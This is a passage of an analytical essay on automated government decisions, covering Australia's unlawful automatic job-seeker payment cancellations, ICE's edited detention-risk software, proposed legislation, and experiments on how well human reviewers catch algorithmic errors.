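Both agencies had quality checks, but none of them caught the error. Before each new release, the employment department tested the system against the "business rules", its written description of what the software should do. Under those rules, a failure without an excuse still led to cancellation, so a tester who entered such a failure and saw the payment stop would have recorded a pass.

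Services Australia had a program that checked whether legislation supported its decisions, and a team that investigated cases where customers had suffered serious harm. The Ombudsman thought neither would likely have detected the problem, because the staff doing the checks shared the agency's belief that automatic cancellation was lawful. Checking more cases would not have helped, because every file would have looked correct to them. Testing a coded rule against its author's own reading of the statute has a similar weakness.

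The Ombudsman's guide advises agencies to start from the legislation and to test again whenever they modify the system. An agency that only retested after modifications would have missed the error, because nobody modified the system in April 2022. Citron's proposal, to test whenever policy changes, fits this case better. A tester could simply have entered a failure without an excuse and checked whether the officer could still leave the payment running.

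The system also had ordinary programming errors. In April 2020, the employment department's IT staff found one that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, and a similar one turned up in June 2021. Together they affected 1,165 job seekers. The department's corrections, released in August and September 2023, caused a third error that led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. A fourth error, present since 2018, put 88 people in the Penalty Zone before Services Australia had finished assessing whether they could meet their obligations. A careful officer could in principle notice errors like these by comparing the dates in a file with the rules.

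The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the whole IT system for the department and finished in June 2025. It found the system increasingly unstable, partly because of design flaws and the unexpected effects of repeated changes. It also found that the system's logic did not match the framework's policy and legislative intent, and could give no assurance about the integrity or appropriateness of the decisions. These findings suggest that the problems extended well beyond the one provision the Ombudsman had investigated, though they don't show how many other decisions were wrong.

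### Ten months between the warning and the pause

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising the employment department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. The Secretary paused the cancellations on 4 July, and the final advice arrived in September.

If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly over the period, about 350 of them came after the lawyers' warning and more than 100 after the draft advice. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. By March 2024, the department knew enough to act. By continuing in the meantime, it made job seekers bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful. A wrongly cancelled payment leaves someone without money for food or rent, whereas a pause only delays some penalties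 that may turn out to be lawful. That difference is a reason to stop early even if the legal doubt is only moderate.

The department did not publicly announce the pause. It mentioned the problem in a data release in late November 2024, a day after its staff first briefed the Ombudsman's office. The Australian Council of Social Service, an advocacy group, separately raised concerns with the office on 6 December.

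Another 45 people wrongly had their payments cancelled automatically after the July pause. These cancellations were made under a different provision, section 42AM, which applies to people who do not meet a "reconnection requirement" within four weeks of learning about it. The Secretary paused cancellations under that section on 24 September 2024. That month, the department found that the software was counting the four weeks from the wrong notice, which gave people two days too few. In March 2025 the Secretary also paused cancellations for refusing or losing a job, along with the one-week and two-week payment reductions in the Penalty Zone. In its response to the August report, Services Australia said that cancellations and reductions would not resume until both it and the Secretary were assured that decisions followed the law.

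### The protections that parliament had ordered

The 2022 Act that introduced the discretion also required the Secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a binding set of rules on natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility in digital employment services. Parliament added the requirement after advocates warned about automation. The Secretary had still not made the framework when the Ombudsman reported more than three years later.

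The department had drafted a framework and consulted on it during 2022 and 2023. After the Robodebt Royal Commission reported in July 2023, the Secretary delayed the framework to make it consistent with new whole-of-government rules that the Attorney-General's Department was preparing. The Ombudsman replied that the Secretary could have made the framework and revised it later. The Act set no deadline, but the Ombudsman did not accept that this allowed an indefinite delay.

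The draft framework required quality assurance of technological processes and reasonable transparency for the people affected. The Ombudsman thought these safeguards could have reduced the risk of the cancellations. The department said that the draft mostly put existing protections into law, and those protections had failed. A framework that required an independent comparison of the software with the statute would have been more useful than one that gave legal force to the department's usual tests.

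### Compensation and the December 2025 report

The employment department reviewed all the cancellations under section 42AF(2). By 1 December 2025, it had recommended immediate compensation for 651 of the 964 people, and 604 of them had received a total of $872,963.80. The average was about $1,445 each, close to four weeks of payments at the lowest JobSeeker rate.

The Ombudsman found this approach unfair in December 2025. People who wanted more compensation had to track down old records to prove their losses, even though the agencies had made the mistake. Of the 313 people for whom the department did not recommend compensation, only 54 had sent more information for a second review. The Ombudsman recommended that the department consider the full effect of the error, including non-financial losses, and help people explain those losses before deciding on a sum.

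Other findings in the report suggest that officers might not have used the discretion well even if they had it. An officer at Services Australia relies largely on the provider's records to judge a person's circumstances, and the Ombudsman found that providers passed on too little. An officer could ask whether cancellation was appropriate and still get the answer wrong because the file did not mention that the person was homeless. Reviewers also overturned a high proportion of providers' decisions, so the demerits that brought people to the Penalty Zone were unreliable. The Ombudsman therefore recommended that providers keep better records and that Services Australia's letters explain why it rejected a particular excuse.

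The report also criticised the automatic suspension of payments when someone in the Penalty Zone misses a task. The suspension comes before any penalty and makes the penalty harder to challenge. The Ombudsman wanted people to have time, ideally five days, to get back in touch or give a valid reason before the suspension. Those who replied in time could keep their payment, so there would be a check before the suspension took effect without staff having to open every file.

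The number of unlawful cancellations may be far higher than 964, the official count for section 42AF(2), if other provisions are included. A Guardian headline from September 2025 gave an outside estimate of more than 300,000, based on a "new analysis". The Ombudsman cites the headline when mentioning concerns about section 42AM but does not adopt the figure. The two figures should not be treated as counts of the same decisions.

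### An algorithm that aged-care assessors could not override

While the agencies were still repairing the job-seeker system, the government introduced a similar problem in aged care when it began using the Integrated Assessment Tool to set the level of support older people receive at home. Trained assessors could not change the result, even if they thought it was wrong. The tool excluded human judgement from the start, whereas the job-seeker system had done so lawfully until the statute changed.

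In a July 2026 Senate debate (OpenAustralia, 2026), a supporter of a bill to change this said it would let qualified assessors override or adjust the tool's recommendation. Decision notices would also have to explain how the tool and the assessor's judgement each affected the outcome. This explanation would give an outsider some evidence of whether the assessor had judged the case at all.

The government eventually allowed some overrides after complaints, an Ombudsman investigation and pressure from the Senate. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) quotes Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, objecting that this change covers only results that are "clearly incorrect". In the job-seeker case, the man who arrived six hours late had failed to meet an obligation and had no excuse, so a cancellation would not have been clearly incorrect, though it might have been too harsh.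 The officer could help him under the discretion in section 42AF(2), but could not have done so under an override limited to clear errors.

### The government's framework and the Chaney bill

In July 2026, the government announced a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies, with the Attorney-General in charge, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). Three years earlier, the Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended such a framework and a body to monitor automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department had already consulted on the idea in *Use of automated decision-making by government*.

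From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require privacy policies to state what kinds of personal information computer programs use and what types of decisions they make. The duty is needed. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the privacy regulator examined the websites of 23 agencies with power to automate decisions and found a lack of transparency. But a statement that software cancels payments would not have revealed that the software was applying a repealed rule.

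Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026 to put the Royal Commission's two recommendations into law. She accepts that automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently than people, so *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (Chaney, 2026), her March policy paper, proposed requirements that depend on risk. In an April article in The New Daily (2026), she contrasted the automatic calculation of a Medicare rebate after a doctor's appointment, which few people mind, with a program that sets an elderly parent's level of care.

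Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes "mandatory human oversight and override" for high-risk decisions. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a requirement for "human override capability", in a machine-written summary that carries a warning that it may contain errors. Neither description gives a deadline for using the override or requires a person to look at every high-risk case. In her April article, Chaney wanted a person to have the power to review and override an automated outcome "if needed".

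The timing would matter a great deal to a job seeker. If an officer had to confirm a cancellation before it took effect, the payment would continue until the officer confirmed it. A power to reverse the cancellation afterwards would provide review only once the payment had stopped.

Some of the other safeguards are more relevant to what went wrong under section 42AF(2). According to OPAX, the bill would generally forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. This would seem to rule out automatic cancellation after April 2022, but only if officials had noticed that the section now contained a discretion, and they believed that nothing had changed. The bill would also require a risk assessment before an agency automates a decision. An assessment of the job-seeker system in 2018 would have found that the software matched the statute, which then used the word "must",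 so only a new assessment after the amendment could have revealed the problem.

The bill would also create a public register of automated systems and let the Ombudsman audit them. An auditor who compared the current statute with the program would not have relied on the department's belief about what its amendment meant. The difference was one word, and the outside lawyers who noticed the problem in 2023 had been working on another question.

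The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form. An article on Kate Chaney MP's website (2026) reports that the government will probably not support it, because it is developing its own safeguards. Chaney told parliament that the government is also introducing automated tools in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, to determine who is eligible and how much support they get. A critic quoted by iTnews warned that a bill on the scheme would allow automation where officials ordinarily use their own judgement, and would make the resulting decisions harder to review.

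## US immigration detention: a recommendation rule changed inside the software

On 5 June 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) removed "release" from the recommendations that its Risk Classification Assessment software could make to immigration officers. The detention statute stayed the same, and officers kept their discretion to release people. ICE did not consult the public. In the Australian case, by contrast, officials had gained a discretion that their software ignored.

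ICE arrests people whom the government wants to deport. Congress requires it to detain some of them, such as people with certain criminal convictions, while their cases are pending. Under the statute, the government "may" detain most others or "may" release them on conditions or on a bond of at least $1,500. The regulations require a person seeking release to satisfy an officer that they are not dangerous and will attend future hearings. ICE makes this decision within 48 hours of the arrest, without a hearing.

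### From an interview to a recommendation

ICE had introduced the tool nationwide by the end of January 2013, promising more consistent decisions based on risk. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed its rules from more than 1,700 pages of internal documents. An officer interviews the person about matters such as illness, family and housing, and the tool adds records from immigration and criminal databases. It checks whether the law requires detention, then calculates one score for danger and another for flight risk.

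Suppose that in 2013 police stop a woman for driving without a licence, and she has a similar conviction from three years earlier. Each traffic offence adds 2 points, giving her a danger score of 4, the highest score that still counted as low. Her ties to the community reduce her flight score. She lives with close family (−1), has had the same address for a year (−1), has a child who is a US citizen (−2) and has a work permit (−1). Her total of −5 is just low enough to count as a low flight risk. Because both ratings are low, the program recommends release. Without the work permit, she would have been a medium flight risk, and the program would have left the decision to a supervisor. The program could also recommend detention with the option of bond or detention without it.

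The officer could note a disagreement, but a supervisor made the final decision in every case and had to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation. The tool was therefore decision support, with human review before any decision took effect. In early 2013, supervisors overrode about a quarter of its recommendations. The tool recommended release for 0.8 percent of people, while supervisors released 10 percent.

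### The edits

The tool went through 19 versions between 2012 and 2015, including two major revisions. The table follows the same woman through these major revisions and the 2017 edit, assuming that she entered the country unlawfully in 2010 and that her offences are equally recent each time.

| Date of edit | Main changes | Recommendation for her |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edits | – | Release |
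| January 2014 | A danger score of 4 becomes medium; family ties count for more | Supervisor decides |
| February 2015 | Minor traffic offences no longer count; the option of bond disappears; unlawful entry after 1 January 2014 adds 14 points for flight risk | Release |
| June 2017 | The option of release disappears | Release no longer possible |

The 2014 edit was partly meant to reduce how often supervisors overrode the tool. Evans and Koulish object that ICE was fitting its measure of risk to existing detention habits, when the tool was supposed to improve those habits. The 2015 edit matched the tool to the Obama administration's deportation priorities, which included recent arrivals. But someone who is a priority for deportation is not necessarily likely to flee. Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the risk factors and the changes to them, but received none.

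Documents that ICE (2018) released describe the 2017 edit as a response to two executive orders President Trump signed that January. Before the edit, 6 of the tool's rules led to release, 31 to a supervisor's decision and 35 to detention. Afterwards, none led to release, 31 led to a supervisor's decision and 41 to detention. The simplest reading is that ICE changed all six release rules to detention. If so, and if the rest of the 2015 rules stayed in place, the program recommended detention for people rated low for both danger and flight risk, but let a supervisor decide about people rated low for danger and high for flight risk.

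ICE apparently changed the scoring at the same time. According to *Petitioners’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce* (2020), a court filing by the New York Civil Liberties Union and another legal organisation, everyone who had entered unlawfully or on an unknown date now received 14 points. The woman's flight score would have risen from −3 to 11, which is high, although nothing about her had changed.

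### Who could see the changes

ICE announced the edit to field office managers in an email on 6 June 2017. The agency said that all recommendations would now comply with the president's orders and encouraged managers to inform their staff. It did not mention that the tool could no longer recommend release. A supervisor reviewing a case saw the recommendation and the two risk ratings, but did not have to open the factors behind them.

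The people in detention received a notice of the custody decision, but the tool's output was not shown to them, their lawyers, or the immigration judges who later reviewed ICE's decisions. None of them could see the coded rule or the reasons for the result.

Outsiders learned of the changes slowly. Evans, Koulish and several colleagues requested the scoring rules in 2014, and the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, replied that it had no such records. They sued and reached a settlement the day before Trump took office in January 2017. Reuters reported the removal of the release option in June 2018. BuzzFeed News then requested the related documents, and ICE sent it the slides and the email that December. According to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, the organisation also had to sue for data on decisions in New York. The new 14-point rule became known only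 in 2020, when ICE had to hand over its scoring table in the lawsuit that followed.

### Release in New York before and after June 2017

That lawsuit, *Velesaca v. Decker*, challenged what the plaintiffs called a "No-Release Policy" at ICE's New York office. Their main evidence was an analysis by David Hausman, then a doctoral candidate in political science. Federal judge Alvin Hellerstein quoted the analysis in his May 2020 opinion in *Velesaca v. Wolf*.

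| New York decisions | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| People rated low for both danger and flight | 874 | 322 |
| – released | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| – offered bond | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| – detained without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |
| All cases: released or offered bond | 29% | under 2% |

NYCLU's *Class Petition for Writ of Habeas Corpus and Class Complaint* (2020) describes a fall in the release rate for low-risk people from 47 to 3 percent. The first figure includes releases on bond and the second seems not to. When both include bonds, the rate falls from 47 to just under 4 percent.

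The fall is too large to be chance, but the software edit was only one of several changes. In February 2017, ICE instructed officers in a memorandum to grant release "sparingly". ICE's arrests nationwide rose 38 percent in the administration's first 100 days compared with a year earlier, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *The Trump Administration at Six Months*. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, found that officers in New York began departing from the tool's recommendations that February, four months before the edit. They describe the edit as formalising this shift.

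About 40 percent of all people arrested in 2013 and 2014 were released or offered bond. The average up to June 2017 was 29 percent, so the rate must have fallen well before the edit, perhaps partly because the tool had stopped recommending bond in 2015.

The edit also can't directly explain most of the overall fall. Of the 3,946 people who were released or offered bond before June 2017, only 409 had two low ratings. Since 2014, the tool had also recommended release for some people rated low for danger and medium for flight risk, but supervisors had evidently released many others without such a recommendation, and they stopped doing that too.

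*When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, by the data scientist Eli Talbert (2026), cites a study that estimated the software's own effect and found that removing the option cut releases by half. If that held for low-risk people in New York, their release rate would have fallen from 40 to about 20 percent, but it fell to 3 percent. The edit may well have had a large effect, but the New York figures by themselves show only the combined effect of the software, the new instructions and the officers' own choices.

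### ICE's defence and the court's order

ICE denied that its New York office had a no-release policy. William Joyce, the office's deputy director, said officers considered each person individually. He said that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year were of people with a conviction or a pending criminal charge, and that more people nationwide were missing their hearings after release. ICE also argued that the tool was referring more cases to supervisors and that officers were departing from its recommendations more often.

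Some of this is persuasive. The lead plaintiff, Jose Velesaca, had two convictions for drunk driving, which the tool had treated as a high danger since 2014, and an immigration judge later denied him bond. But Hellerstein noted that ICE did not claim that the people it arrested had become markedly more dangerous around 2017. If anything, they seem to have become less dangerous. According to NYCLU's complaint, the share of people arrested in New York who had no convictions rose from 13 percent in 2016 to 36 percent in 2019, which should have led to more releases.

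At the end of March 2020, Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction. For people who had not yet had a bond hearing, it barred the New York office from applying stricter release practices than it had used before 6 June 2017. ICE had argued that detainees could ask an immigration judge to release them. Hellerstein answered that a later hearing does not remedy the time people spend in detention waiting for it. According to the complaint, the wait for a first appearance ranged from several weeks to nearly three months, and judges granted bond to about 40 percent of the people who had a hearing.

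In November 2020, after the order, ICE official Judith Almodovar testified that the New York office still used the edited tool and considered its recommendations. The office had added a worksheet on which officers recorded their reasons, but nobody was assigned to review the completed worksheets. In December, the plaintiffs asked the court to order a return to the earlier version of the software.

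A court did restrict the tool in a different case, *Garcia Ramirez v. ICE*, which concerned unaccompanied children who turn 18 in government custody. ICE's *Use of Risk Classification Assessment Tool in Age Out Determinations* (2020), a draft message to staff, tells officers not to run the tool when deciding whether to detain these young people, because it "never recommends release". Officers could still use it to set the security level once they had decided to detain someone.

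The injunction did not bring lasting change in New York. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) summarises lawyers' claim that the office released one person and offered no one bond between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8 percent. Those figures imply only about 500 cases, and most of the period was before Trump returned to the presidency. They do not show whether officers still used the tool or whether it could recommend release again.

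### When an edit becomes a rule

Two exemptions from the duty to invite public comment on a new rule could cover ICE's edit. One is for changes to an agency's internal procedure. The other is for general statements of policy, which describe how an agency intends to use its discretion but leave officials free to decide otherwise. ICE could argue that the tool only organises the work of supervisors, who remain free to release anyone. Its slides describe the tool's output as "simply a recommendation".

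The counterargument is Citron's point that courts look at conduct. The policy statement in her example had 8 exceptions in about 300 cases, and Hellerstein cites a policy with 4 exceptions in 100. NYCLU's complaint alleges that the New York office departed from the tool's recommendations to detain in less than 1 percent of cases. By that measure, the recommendation was more binding than either policy.

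One weakness of this comparison is that officers may have agreed with the software because of the instructions they received in February 2017. If so, they would have detained the same people without the edit. A departure rate below 1 percent is therefore good evidence that some policy bound the officers, but weaker evidence that the policy was in the software.

Hellerstein found that a no-release policy probably existed and that it conflicted with the statute and regulations, at least without notice and comment. He did not hold that the edit was itself a rule. He also mentioned a different requirement, that an agency may not silently abandon an earlier policy. This might fit software better, and ICE could meet it by acknowledging the change and giving reasons, without necessarily holding a public consultation.

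Requiring public comment on every edit would be excessive. It would have delayed the 2015 correction that stopped counting minor traffic offences, which helped people like the woman in the example. Talbert therefore proposes requiring it only if an edit substantially changes the results or the lines of reasoning open to officials, in a system that meets three conditions:

- officials must use the system in decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests;
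- its design limits the legally permissible reasoning across cases;
- that design shapes the official record that courts review.

Talbert's main example is the software that examiners must use for federal disability claims. It leads them through a series of screens and generates the official explanation of the decision. As a result, a court can't tell whether an argument is missing because the examiner rejected it or because the software left no place for it.

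Talbert considers the ICE edit an even stronger example because it removed an outcome. But the edit removed only a recommendation, and the third condition may not be met, since immigration judges never saw the tool's output. A test that depends on the official record could exempt a system because the agency had hidden it more thoroughly. A better test for detention decisions would be the first condition and a large effect on results.

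Calo and Citron (2020) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that legislatures give agencies power because of their expertise and ability to respond flexibly, so an agency that relies on software it can't justify weakens the case for giving it that power. Public comment would have required ICE to explain why a person it rated a low danger and a low flight risk should not be recommended for release.

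Talbert would require agencies to publish the main features of the software's design, but not its source code. In June 2017, ICE had already put most of what the public needed on a slide, which showed that the number of rules leading to release would fall from six to zero.

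## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

According to the plaintiffs in *Velesaca*, officers in New York almost never departed from the software's recommendations to detain, but nobody knows how many of those recommendations were wrong. Researchers avoid this problem with experiments in which they know the right answer or deliberately supply wrong advice, so they can count how often reviewers correct the errors.

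In *Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people defer to algorithms in public-sector decisions. Participants assessed a teacher using a prediction that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of low performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Accepting advice when it fits one's prejudice is called selective agreement. Civil servants who later did the same task did not show it, but they took part soon after a Dutch scandal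 over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from a machine with advice from a human. Most other experiments compare people who get wrong advice with people who get correct advice or none. The second comparison matters more to a claimant, because a reviewer who follows the machine's wrong advice lets the error through, even if they would have followed a mistaken colleague just as readily.

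### Recruiters and bankers with a biased program

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. First, 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between the two people in each of 12 pairs drawn from this group, as if hiring or lending. The professionals earned more if a person they had chosen did well.

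One group of 460 chose without help. Another 474 saw grades from a program that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 saw grades from a program that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the biased program as often as the fair one. Those without a program had leaned towards women, and the biased program turned this into a preference for men. The fair program removed the gender gap but did not reduce bias by nationality.

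Yet the professionals did not simply defer to the software. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following either program. Their preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, affected their choices about as much with a program as without one. So the experiment shows that reviewers keep their prejudices when they use software. It is weaker evidence for selective agreement, because a program that matched a reviewer's prejudice did not clearly strengthen that prejudice.

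### Wrong advice on mammograms and food assistance

Green (2021) describes two forms of automation bias in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. A reviewer may follow a wrong output despite evidence against it, or overlook a problem because the software raised no alert. Most experiments test only the first form.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes such a test by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong.

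| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The study compared these results with those for right suggestions, so the drop in accuracy combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of good advice.

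Language models produce similar errors in benefits work. US states increasingly use AI to manage these programmes, and advocates see little evidence of safeguards, according to Axios (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026). *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles non-profits who help people apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance so that each caseworker saw a set that was between 53 and 100 percent correct.

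The control group answered 49 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 70 percent for the caseworkers with suggestions. To measure the effect of wrong advice, Gosciak and colleagues looked at 35 questions that at least some participants saw with a wrong suggestion. Accuracy on these was 38 percent without a suggestion, 73 percent with a correct one and about 20 percent with a wrong one. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds, though only four of the 35 questions were easy.

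The caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between the accuracy they perceived and its actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also rejected good advice, answering only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly even when every suggestion was right.

The chatbot was still useful on average. On the 35 questions, correct suggestions raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 18. If those effects held in general, suggestions would raise overall accuracy as long as more than about a third of them were right (18/53 = 34 percent). Even then, some applicants would get wrong answers that the caseworker would have got right alone. The participants advise applicants about many programmes and do not decide claims, so government staff who specialise in food assistance might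 notice more of the errors.

Wrong advice had a smaller effect on the medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), who estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25 percent. They made their own estimate before seeing the software's. They then moved to the other side of the threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a right answer in 38. The resulting automation bias rate of 7 percent (38/560) understates the share of wrong advice they accepted, because the 560 include assessments in which the software was right.

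*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, often on tasks they knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their real jobs. An office therefore can't assume that its own staff will miss as many errors as the participants in a published experiment.

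### Too little time, information or power

Reviewers can also miss errors without trusting a machine too much. American courts review millions of default judgments a year, in which a creditor or other claimant wins because the defendant did not respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) presents an audit of 188 debt cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted such a judgment. In 4 percent, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, 10 percent contained inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum, and 32 percent had errors that needed correcting before judgment. The defendants had prior human review, at least formally, but it failed some of them, who were in much the same position as the people who never answered Centrelink's letters. The audit covers only judgments that the court granted, so it can't show how many bad claims the court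 had caught.

Lack of time is a likely cause of missed errors, since the courts are overwhelmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure seemed to make the experts' mistakes larger when they abandoned right answers, but it did not make them abandon right answers more often.

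*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which eight adjudicators at Colorado's unemployment insurance office wrote follow-up questions for old claims. Quality reviewers, who did not know where each set of questions came from, compared those the adjudicators wrote without AI with those the office had originally sent. They preferred the new questions in 56 percent of comparisons and the original ones in 26 percent. The adjudicators may have written better questions because they had no backlog during the trial, but they may also have been more skilled than average or taken more care because researchers were watching.

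Whether overriding the software improves decisions depends partly on what information the reviewer has. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of 62 judges in which some made better decisions than an algorithm recommended. When the researchers then trained a model on details from the case reports, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances, it predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately than before, but not the other judges' decisions. This suggests that the better judges were using facts the algorithm lacked. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) reports that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the erroneous risk scores they saw, as Green acknowledges.

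Reviewers' lack of power to change a result is harder to study in experiments, which usually let the participant decide. The evidence comes from real systems, such as the Australian aged-care tool whose results assessors could not change. Reviewers can also lack this power in practice when the rules grant it. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Training these professionals to spot errors would do little if they expected their employer to disapprove of the correction.

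### Which remedies worked

Telling people to be careful has not worked well. The recruiters and bankers knew which program might lead them to discriminate and still followed it. Training reduces some aspects of automation bias but does not eliminate it, according to the studies Green reviews. Explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people received an explanation of an algorithm and used the algorithm over several rounds, but did not learn to disregard its poor advice. Gosciak and colleagues suggest warnings, confidence scores and word-for-word citations of policy, but did not test them. They caution that warnings may also discourage people from following good advice.

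Changing the reviewer's task looks more promising. Green cites experiments on having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, which can improve their final decision. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* worked in this order and seldom reversed their initial decisions, but the study had no comparison group that saw the advice first. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people show less automation bias when they have to answer to others for their decisions.

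*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* describes the most practical success, a tool that uses language models to compare a case file with a fixed list of legal requirements. For each requirement, it gives a recommendation and cites documents that the reviewer can open and check. In a controlled study with 66 law students, the tool reduced errors by up to 62 percent and time by up to 34 percent compared with unaided work, with the best results on requirements that involved searching through many documents. The benefit in a busy court could be larger, because court staff have less time and fewer resources than the students had, but for the same reason staff might not open the citations.

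A similar idea failed in Colorado, at least on average. Magesh and colleagues gave the adjudicators a language model that suggested topics and drafted follow-up questions. All eight found it useful, but across 788 drafts it saved an average of four seconds, a difference that could easily be chance, and the quality reviewers saw no clear improvement. This is a good reason not to judge a tool by whether staff like it. Two adjudicators who said the tool often gave them new topics wrote better questions with it, which narrowed the gap between them and their colleagues. The model was small because the data could not leave the state's computers, and a stronger one might do better.

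The best result for people working with software comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in which an algorithm gave workers real-time support on some of their decisions about which reports to investigate. Access to the algorithm reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21 percent and reduced the surveillance of Black children. Because the comparison was with workers who had no algorithm, the trial shows that the software improved workers' decisions, but it can't show how many of the software's errors they caught.

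### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some require a person to keep discretion, and the strictest call for "meaningful" oversight. He argues that all of them assume people can catch the software's errors, an ability people mostly lack.

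An agency can easily satisfy a ban on decisions by software alone by adding an employee who approves everything. Letting people override the software does not solve the problem if they use that discretion badly. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green found no policy that defined meaningful oversight. He also points to an old difficulty with automation, that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions.

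Green also concludes that a duty of human oversight can do harm by making a bad system look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing people. The court was worried about errors, bias and due process, but relied on judges' discretion to address these concerns. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score has no purpose if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, all the court's original concerns still apply.

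Oversight also gives an agency someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a mistaken facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers should have investigated further, but they had not chosen the system. The European Union's data protection supervisor warns agencies against using a human in the process to deflect accountability (EDPS 2025).

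Green's case is strongest for predictions, where the reviewer often knows no more than the software and can't check the answer until much later, if ever. Decisions based on legal rules can be easier to review, because a caseworker who has the documents can check the facts straight away. The child-welfare results show that Green is too pessimistic if he means that staff can hardly ever correct an algorithm. But his point about blame holds even if reviewers catch most errors, because the agency can still blame them for the rest.

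### Measuring the reviewers

The article in The Parliament Magazine draws a different lesson from the failures. It argues that human oversight can work and that EU law should require tests of whether it does. An agency could borrow the method of Gosciak and colleagues by mixing files with known wrong outputs into a reviewer's ordinary work, with safeguards so that none of them takes effect. It would then count two things:

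- the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects;
- the false override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes for the worse.

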